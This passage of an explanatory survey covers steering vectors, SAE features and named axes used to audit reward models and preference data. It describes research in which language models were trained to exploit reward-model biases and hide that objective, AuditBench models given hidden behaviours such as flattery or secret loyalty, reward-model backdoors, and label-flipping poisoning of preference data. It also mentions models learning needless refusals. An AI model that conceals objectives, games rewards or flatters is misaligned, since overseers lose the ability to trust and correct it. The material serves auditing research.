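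Steering vectors keep much of their meaning despite this argument. Rotating a recommender's factors can turn an action axis into a blend of action and romance, but adding v₀ to a politeness vector doesn't change its effect on the output. All the equivalent vectors share the same Jv, which could still correspond to politeness. A researcher could also choose the shortest of these vectors, which has no component in the null space.

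The ambiguity matters more if someone uses the vector as a detector. Suppose the model ignores the third of three coordinates, so that v = (1, 0, 0) and v′ = (1, 0, 5) steer it identically. For a text with activations h = (0, 0, 1), the reading v · h is 0 and v′ · h is 5. A monitor that used v′ would flag the text because of a coordinate that has no effect on the output.

Testing a vector on only one trait leaves much more ambiguity, even without a null space. Adding v changes a politeness score by approximately g · v, where g is the score's gradient. Fixing that one number leaves 4,095 of 4,096 dimensions free. Most vectors that raise politeness equally will differ in Jv and so have different side effects, as did the methods that Abootorabi and colleagues compared.

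### What the equivalence tests show

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their argument on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each v from 50 pairs of prompts and used classifiers to score the steered text. To compare two vectors, they used Cohen's d (the difference between the average scores divided by the standard deviation) and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

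They first added random vectors of length one, perpendicular to v. With ten random vectors per trait, the average d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. This is weak evidence against the idea that v is special. If v has length 10, adding such a vector turns it by only about 6 degrees. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction also has a typical cosine of about 1/64 with any direction that matters for the trait. The scores would therefore hardly change even if the model were sensitive to every direction and v were the only true politeness direction.

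The results were also less uniform than these averages suggest. With 50 random directions per trait, the average d exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten trait-model combinations. In another experiment, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on familiar kinds of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores, but greater variance would normally make d smaller, because the standard deviation is its denominator.

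For sentiment in Llama, v and the first principal component of the activations for the same prompts have a cosine of −0.54, so they point in partly opposite directions, yet their measured effects differed by only 0.19. Across all ten such comparisons, the cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32 and the difference in effects, d, stayed below 0.27.

How much this shows depends on whether both vectors changed the trait. Suppose the average sentiment score is 0.50 without steering. Scores of 0.80 and 0.78 with the two vectors would be good evidence that different directions can do the same job. Scores of 0.51 and 0.50 would also give a small d, but only because neither vector had much effect. The published table gives the difference between the two vectors but no unsteered score. One chart includes a steering strength of zero, but it compares v with v plus a random addition, not with the principal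 component. The paper's numbers therefore don't establish that two nearly opposite vectors both steer sentiment.

Another test is evidence against a large null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath made the perpendicular vector as long as v and measured how far it moved the logits. It moved them 54% to 105% as far as v did, whereas it should have moved them little if the model ignored most directions.

They emphasise a different comparison, in which adding the perpendicular vector changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length, by a ratio of 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen. But adding a perpendicular vector of length L moves the activations by L, while replacing v with a random vector moves them by about √2 × L, so the difference in distance alone would produce a ratio of about 0.71. Llama's ratios were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, mainly because v moved its logits more than the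 perpendicular vector did, which makes v look less interchangeable with other directions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate of the null space is also indirect. They found that activations in Llama's middle layer varied noticeably in only 59 of 4,096 dimensions, and they treat the rest as directions that don't affect the model. But a push along a direction can affect the model strongly even if its activations vary little in that direction. The sample was also small for this purpose, since 200 activations, one per prompt, can vary in at most 199 dimensions. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether these directions match the null space of J. Their warning about steering results is sound, but the side effects measured by Mittal and colleagues and by Abootorabi and colleagues support it better than these tests do.

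### Which vectors are likely to work

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a way to predict how well a vector will steer before anyone uses it. For a steering vector μ and the two sets of training texts behind it, they compute

separation = ‖μ‖² / (total variance within the first set + total variance within the second)

Separation is high when the two sets are far apart and each is tightly clustered. How well μ steers was measured on multiple-choice questions, by how fast the model's preference for the target answer grew as larger multiples of μ were added.

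Across six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, separation correlated with this rate at 0.76, and at 0.69 to 0.82 within individual models. Part of this correlation may arise because a longer μ gives a stronger push at the same setting. But the average cosine between μ and the differences for individual pairs, which doesn't depend on the length of μ, predicted the rate nearly as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82.

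Bhattarai and Alhanai used artificial data to investigate why. They built activations from known features and made the two sets differ only in how much of one target feature they contained. Separation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between μ and the target's true direction. Low separation therefore suggests that μ may be largely noise, and a developer can compute separation without generating any text.

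High separation between polite and impolite texts doesn't confirm that a direction represents politeness, because a difference in length between the texts would raise it too. A developer could use separation to discard weak candidates, then test the rest on short polite replies and long rude ones. Measuring other traits during steering would catch some of the remaining directions that mix politeness with something else.

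### Detecting, controlling and judging

A direction can detect a trait without controlling it. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer a personality questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then fitted a direction to the model's activations for each of the Big Five traits, such as extraversion. Directions fitted at the last token of the prompt cleanly separated adjectives associated with the high and low ends of each trait. But those directions did not reliably steer the model, and neither did the directions of greatest variance.

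Directions fitted to the average over the whole prompt worked better. When the model had to choose five statements from a list of ten, they shifted its choices from introverted to extraverted statements. This effect disappeared when the prompt described an extraverted character, and the directions had little visible effect on open-ended answers.

The best direction for detecting a concern can differ from the best direction for changing it. Suppose one coordinate of the activations equals politeness plus length and another equals length alone. Subtracting the second from the first isolates politeness, so the best detector is the direction (1, −1). Adding that vector to the activations raises politeness by 2 but also lowers length by 1. Adding (1, 0) raises only politeness, but (1, 0) is a poor detector because long texts also score highly on it.

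A model may also use a direction when it judges options, and showing this takes several kinds of evidence. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion vectors in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating based on its wins and losses. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

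They then added a vector to the activations for half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would then have a 77% chance with "blissful" and a 15% chance with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the size of a vector's effect correlated at 0.85 with how well it had predicted the original choices. So in this case, the vectors that predict the model's choices also change them. There is less evidence that each vector represents the specific emotion it is named after, because the same pattern would appear if every vector worked through a shared component for pleasant versus unpleasant.

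Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a direction that represents how favourably a model rates a task. They had two models choose between pairs of tasks, converted the choices into scores, and fitted a direction that predicts the scores from activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

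The direction seems to follow the model's evaluation of a task as the context changes, rather than merely describe the task's content. In Gemma, harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower than harmless ones on the same topics, but 1.15 higher when a prompt told the model to play an evil character. A predictor that used a separate model's embeddings of the same conversations scored the harmful tasks lower in both cases.

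To test steering, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. At either end of the range they used, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99% of the time. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The vector predicted choices best at layer 32 but controlled them best at layer 23, so picking a layer by predictive accuracy alone would have missed the strongest effect.

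This is much better evidence that a model uses a direction than a change in the tone of its text would be. Removing the direction from the activations and checking whether choices become less consistent would be a useful further test, because a model can respond to an added vector that it doesn't normally rely on. "Preference" is also a very broad name for the direction. In both models the same direction separates true statements from false ones, and in Gemma it can steer choices under several personas. Like the weights w in a reward model, the direction ranks the options without showing whether honesty, safety or some other concern put one above another.

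## What named axes would let an overseer check

Named axes are better for finding problems than for ruling them out. Suppose people tend to reject the responses that score high on a feature called "refuses toxic requests". If an overseer reads those responses and confirms that the name fits, they have found a problem, even if every other feature is useless. If no such feature turns up, the overseer has learned much less, because the list may be missing that feature, just as X's model lacks the second axis along which some notes divide raters. The table shows which of the five tests an axis should pass before anyone relies on it.

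| Question | Tests to pass first |
|---|---|
| Can a dataset measure a concern? | Fidelity, and coverage before answering "no" |
| Do annotators reward something unwanted? | Fidelity |
| Does a reward model reward it? | Fidelity and intervention |
| What has a system inferred about a person? | Fidelity against outside records, and coverage before answering "nothing" |
| Has training shifted a model along an axis? | Stability, fidelity, and transfer to the trained model |

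### Gaps in a dataset

If a feature faithfully represents a difference between responses, such as Movva and colleagues' example of secular and traditional values, an overseer can use at least some pairs in the dataset to measure people's preferences about that difference.

An SAE with 32 features finds only the most common differences between responses, so a concern can be present in the dataset without having a feature. An overseer with a particular concern in mind can instead have a language model check a random sample of pairs for it. If the responses differ on that concern in none of 300 pairs, and the language model judges accurately, the overseer can be 95% confident that they differ on it in fewer than 1% of pairs in the whole dataset.

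### Preferences a developer would reject

A feature can matter here even if it isn't the reason annotators chose as they did, but its name has to fit the pairs the developer plans to change.

Movva and colleagues found that LMArena voters tend to reject refusals, so they swapped the chosen and rejected labels on up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a small reward model on the relabelled data. When trained without swaps, the model answered 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 correctly. Guessing would score 25%, so the model had learned to favour unsafe responses. With 1,000 swaps it scored 46.2%, and its accuracy on other subjects did not change by more than the margin of error.

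The same dislike of refusals had affected LMArena's rankings of chatbots. When the researchers recalculated the rankings with the swapped labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Anyone could have searched the data for refusals, but only if they already suspected that voters disliked them. Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method that prompts a language model to explain people's choices, missed this preference. Swapping the labels also replaces the voters' judgement with the developer's, and identifying a feature can't justify that choice of values.

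Researchers can also start from a change in behaviour and look for its source. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire studied OLMo 2 7B, an open language model that began to comply with certain harmful requests after training on preference data. They used 150 such requests to compute a direction in the same way as a steering vector, contrasting the harmful answers with the earlier refusals. They then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the chosen and rejected responses matched this direction, and retrained the model on edited data.

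| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

The direction also passed an intervention test, in which adding it to the earlier version of the model made that version comply. Ranking the pairs with the direction cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 using GPT-5 mini as a judge. The direction did better than the judge when the researchers removed many pairs, but worse when they removed only a few.

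"Compliance" would be a safer name for this direction than "harm". One of the five top-ranked pairs rewards a poem that mocks a public figure's appearance, and one of the five bottom-ranked pairs rewards a refusal to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. Removing the top-ranked pairs did not make the model refuse more harmless requests in Goodfire's tests. But an overseer who treated the bottom-ranked pairs as examples of good safety training would teach the model some needless refusals.

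### Habits of a reward model

A reward model may not learn a preference that is in the data, and it can learn to reward features that no annotator intended to reward. Checking for either problem requires an intervention, such as adding flattery to a hundred responses and scoring them again.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studies reward models whose choices change when someone paraphrases the text, injects misleading material, or uses a backdoor (a trigger planted during training). SAE features detected these disturbances far better than raw activations did. The researchers then suppressed 200 features linked to the disturbances and, as a control, 200 random features. At equal accuracy on undisturbed comparisons, suppressing the linked features corrected more errors from backdoors and injected text, but suppressing random features worked about as well for paraphrases. Without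 this control, an overseer might have credited the linked features with an effect on paraphrase errors that random features also had.

None of this requires the features to have names. Names become important when the overseer has to decide whether a habit is acceptable.

### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing exercise in which four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective. The model exploited biases in reward models and concealed this. Some of the same researchers describe the exercise and rebuild the model from Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025).

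They first trained Llama on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a liking for film recommendations or for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to prefer responses that exploited these biases, leaving out five. The model also came to exploit those five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just the specific behaviors it was trained on. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim when questioned.

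In the original exercise, information about the biases came out in 11.4% of attempts when the model continued a text that described the assistant in the third person, and in 1.2% when it wrote the user's next message. On the rebuilt model, both methods and automated questioning almost never worked.

Sheshadri and colleagues then looked inside the rebuilt model with a published SAE. Unlike the SAE used in the original interpretability audit, this one had not been trained on the invented documents. The researchers found that one of the 20 strongest features at the start of the assistant's turn was active whenever the model exploited a bias. It responded to needless decimal points, country populations in brackets, and unprompted advice to vote. Someone who noticed what these passages had in common would have a good clue to the hidden objective.

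But the researchers already knew the answer when they examined the feature. In ordinary conversations with the original Llama, the feature is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and also on text about machine learning. An auditor would have learned almost nothing from a name based on that text, such as "technical content". The name would not have transferred to the retrained model, where the feature had acquired an additional meaning. The researchers are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped an auditing team. The result shows that an SAE can contain evidence that questioning misses, but not that auditors would recognise it.

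### What a system has inferred about a person

A recommender's user embedding can hold information that nobody typed in. Kozaczuk and colleagues searched for life events and identified new parents from their purchases, which shows how an overseer could check for such information. The feature's name has to agree with evidence from outside the system, such as survey answers.

The same search is a privacy risk. Companies already look for people who resemble known customers, but they need examples to start from. With named features, they need only a written description. Kozaczuk and colleagues acknowledge that this makes sensitive traits easier to infer for anyone who holds the embeddings and the purchase histories of a few example users.

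They reply that a company can also detect, exclude or remove a named feature, which is much harder when the information is spread through an unlabelled embedding. This works only for traits that have a feature, and other features may still reveal the trait after that one is removed. On the Amazon data, the SAE's features also left 7.5% of the variance in the embeddings unexplained, and some of the information about a sensitive trait could be in that remainder. An overseer can test the removal by training a new classifier on the edited embeddings of people whose answers are known. If the classifier identifies new parents better than chance, the edited embeddings still contain that information.

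A stricter safeguard is to decide in advance what a system may learn about each person. Movva and colleagues did this with the preference for paragraphs over lists, the feature on which annotators in Community Alignment differed most. They fitted a shared model to the less active half of the annotators. For each of the more active ones, they adjusted only the weight on this feature, using one to 16 of that person's conversations. They kept the weight close to the shared value unless the person's choices were good evidence for a different one.

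This raised prediction accuracy, measured by AUC, by up to 1.1%. When there were few conversations to learn from, picking those where the feature was strongest gave larger gains than picking at random. The gain is small, and the researchers accept that unrestricted methods may achieve more, but the system stores one number about each person's taste in formatting and doesn't adapt to their politics. Poor coverage is harmless here because the system is meant to ignore everything else. Fidelity still matters, because if the feature mixed formatting with opinions, the system would personalise both.

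### Shifts during training

Before training on a preference dataset, developers would like to know how it will change the model. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) condenses a dataset into a vector, adds a multiple of that vector to the untrained model's activations, and measures how often an unwanted behaviour, which someone has to choose, appears in the answers.

Bhalla and colleagues' search of the Dolci dataset, which Goodfire also carried out, doesn't have this limitation. According to Ai2 (2026), the research institute that created Dolci and the Olmo models, the researchers traced part of a known loss of safety to individual preference pairs. They also found that training made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. A fixed list of concerns would be unlikely to include that, so this finding shows what unsupervised features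 can add.

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to prevent unwanted changes. One of them, reward shaping, subtracts a feature's score s from the reward:

r′ = r − λs

To see why this works, suppose that training can reach its ideal result, in which each response's new probability is proportional to

(probability before training) × exp(r/β)

where a smaller β lets the model move further from its earlier behaviour. If bold text adds 0.2 to the reward and β is 0.1, training makes a bold response e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as before, relative to an otherwise equal plain one. Subtracting 0.2 for bold text removes this incentive. Reversing the sign of λ strengthens a behaviour instead. In four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising refusals of harmless ones.

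Other behaviours were harder to separate. With most methods, targeting one kind of formatting, such as bold text, also reduced others, such as emoji and tables. SAE features caused fewer side effects but reduced formatting less overall. The researchers also targeted four behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt, including flattery in answers about physics and made-up links in answers about sensitive subjects. Their best method reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in made-up links was statistically significant.

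Questionable fan fiction was another of the four. The researchers filtered matching examples out of the preference data, but training still made the model somewhat more likely to write it. They then found many more similar examples in the data from an earlier stage of training. So an axis can correctly show that a model has shifted without showing which data to change.

### A concern in one comparison out of a hundred

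Suppose that 1% of the comparisons in a dataset involve advice that could get someone killed, and that a reward model scores the dangerous answer higher every time. If the model ranks 75% of all comparisons correctly, fixing these errors would raise its accuracy to 76%. On a test of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so an overseer could easily miss even a complete fix.

Coverage has the same weakness. AUC compares every positive case with every negative case, and if 1% of each kind involve the concern, about 2% of these comparisons include at least one such case (1 − 0.99²). Suppose the reward model orders all of them correctly, while the named features contain nothing about the concern and do no better than chance. The features then lose about 0.01 in AUC. With the average AUC of 0.766 that Movva and colleagues report for reward models, the share of signal covered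 would be

(0.756 − 0.5) / (0.766 − 0.5) = 96%

A list of features could therefore cover 96% of the signal and miss the deadly advice completely.

The features actually cover 67% of the signal on average, which leaves a gap of 0.094 in AUC, large enough for nine concerns of this kind. Much of the gap may come from harmless qualities, such as those that depend on the prompt, but an overseer can't tell that from its size. Even in LMArena, where the features cover 93% of the signal, the remaining gap of 0.016 is more than the deadly advice would account for.

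Coverage also compares the features with a reward model that may be wrong. The features predict LMArena votes almost as well as a reward model does, and a reward model trained on those votes scored 8.9% on safety. Coverage could be 100% even if neither the features nor the reward model responded to a serious concern.

Rare comparisons can have a large effect on training. SAFER swapped only 0.5% of the labels, which lowered a reward model's safety score by eight points. An overseer who reads random pairs needs about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing a concern that occurs in 1% of them, and about 3,000 for the clusters that make up 0.1% of Dolci. The overseer can more efficiently collect or write a hundred pairs that all involve the concern and report the accuracy on those separately, but this works only for concerns that someone has thought of or that a feature has already revealed.

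### False confidence

A list of sensible names can reassure an overseer without helping them find faults. In a study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, participants preferred film profiles they had corrected, even when the corrections didn't improve predictions. Researchers can test for the same risk in audits by planting faults and counting how many an auditor finds.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an auditor could identify the hidden behaviours of 56 language models. Each model had been trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could question a model, use one additional tool and make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

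| Additional tool | Models' behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many automated prompts, with the model answering in character as the user | 53.2% |
| Many automated prompts, with the model continuing raw text | 58.0% |

Sparse autoencoders gave the agent little benefit on any type of model, and a steering vector named "honesty" made its performance worse. Some tools that look inside a model did help with easier cases, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only the weaker training against confessing. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence, but the agent ignored it, lost it among irrelevant results, or failed to turn it into a guess.

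These SAEs described language models in general, not preferences, and a more capable agent might have used them better. Even so, the results are a reason to judge an axis by whether it helps someone find a fault, as well as by whether its name is accurate.

Success rates on planted faults also show how much reassurance a clean audit should give. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden fault, and an audit finds 35.5% of faults and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance of a fault is

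(0.1 × 0.645) / (0.1 × 0.645 + 0.9) = 6.7%

With the best tool, it would be 4.5%. Either way, the audit is worth doing, but it removes only part of the risk. Real faults may also be harder to find than planted ones.

### Training against a published axis

Once developers use an axis as a training target, it can become a worse measure of the concern it is named after. Suppose a published "harm" axis is 0.8 times a true harm direction plus 0.6 times a direction for blunt tone. A model can lower its score by 1 by becoming 1.25 units less harmful, or by becoming 1.67 units less blunt and staying just as harmful. If a less blunt tone is easier to learn, training will favour it.

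Bhalla and colleagues saw a refusal axis weaken after they used it in training. They subtracted a refusal vector from the model's activations on the chosen responses, which made refusals less likely during training, hoping the model would compensate by learning to refuse more strongly. After training, adding the same vector changed the refusal rate less than it had before. A new vector computed from the trained model was also weaker, but by a smaller amount. The researchers suggest that the model learned to work around the vector because the preference data favoured compliance.

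The effect depended on the method. The refusal direction remained more usable when the researchers instead added the vector to the rejected responses or used reward shaping. A developer can therefore check an axis after training as they did, by adding increasing amounts of the vector and measuring the response. As another precaution, the developer can train with one set of axes and audit with another set fitted to different examples.

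Publishing an axis also helps people who want to cause harm. The features SAFER uses to clean preference data can also identify which labels would do the most damage if reversed. Coordinated raters could build rating histories that place them wherever they like on Community Notes' viewpoint factor. Shi and colleagues warn that their method could serve as a blueprint for attacks, and call for better ways to detect tampering with preference data.

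Keeping the axes secret would make such attacks harder, but it would also stop outsiders from checking them. Goodfire could trace Olmo's faults to particular examples because Ai2 had published the preference data, the training recipes and the versions of the model before and after each stage. A developer that doesn't want to publish all this could give outside auditors private access and let them fit their own axes, which the developer would not use in training.
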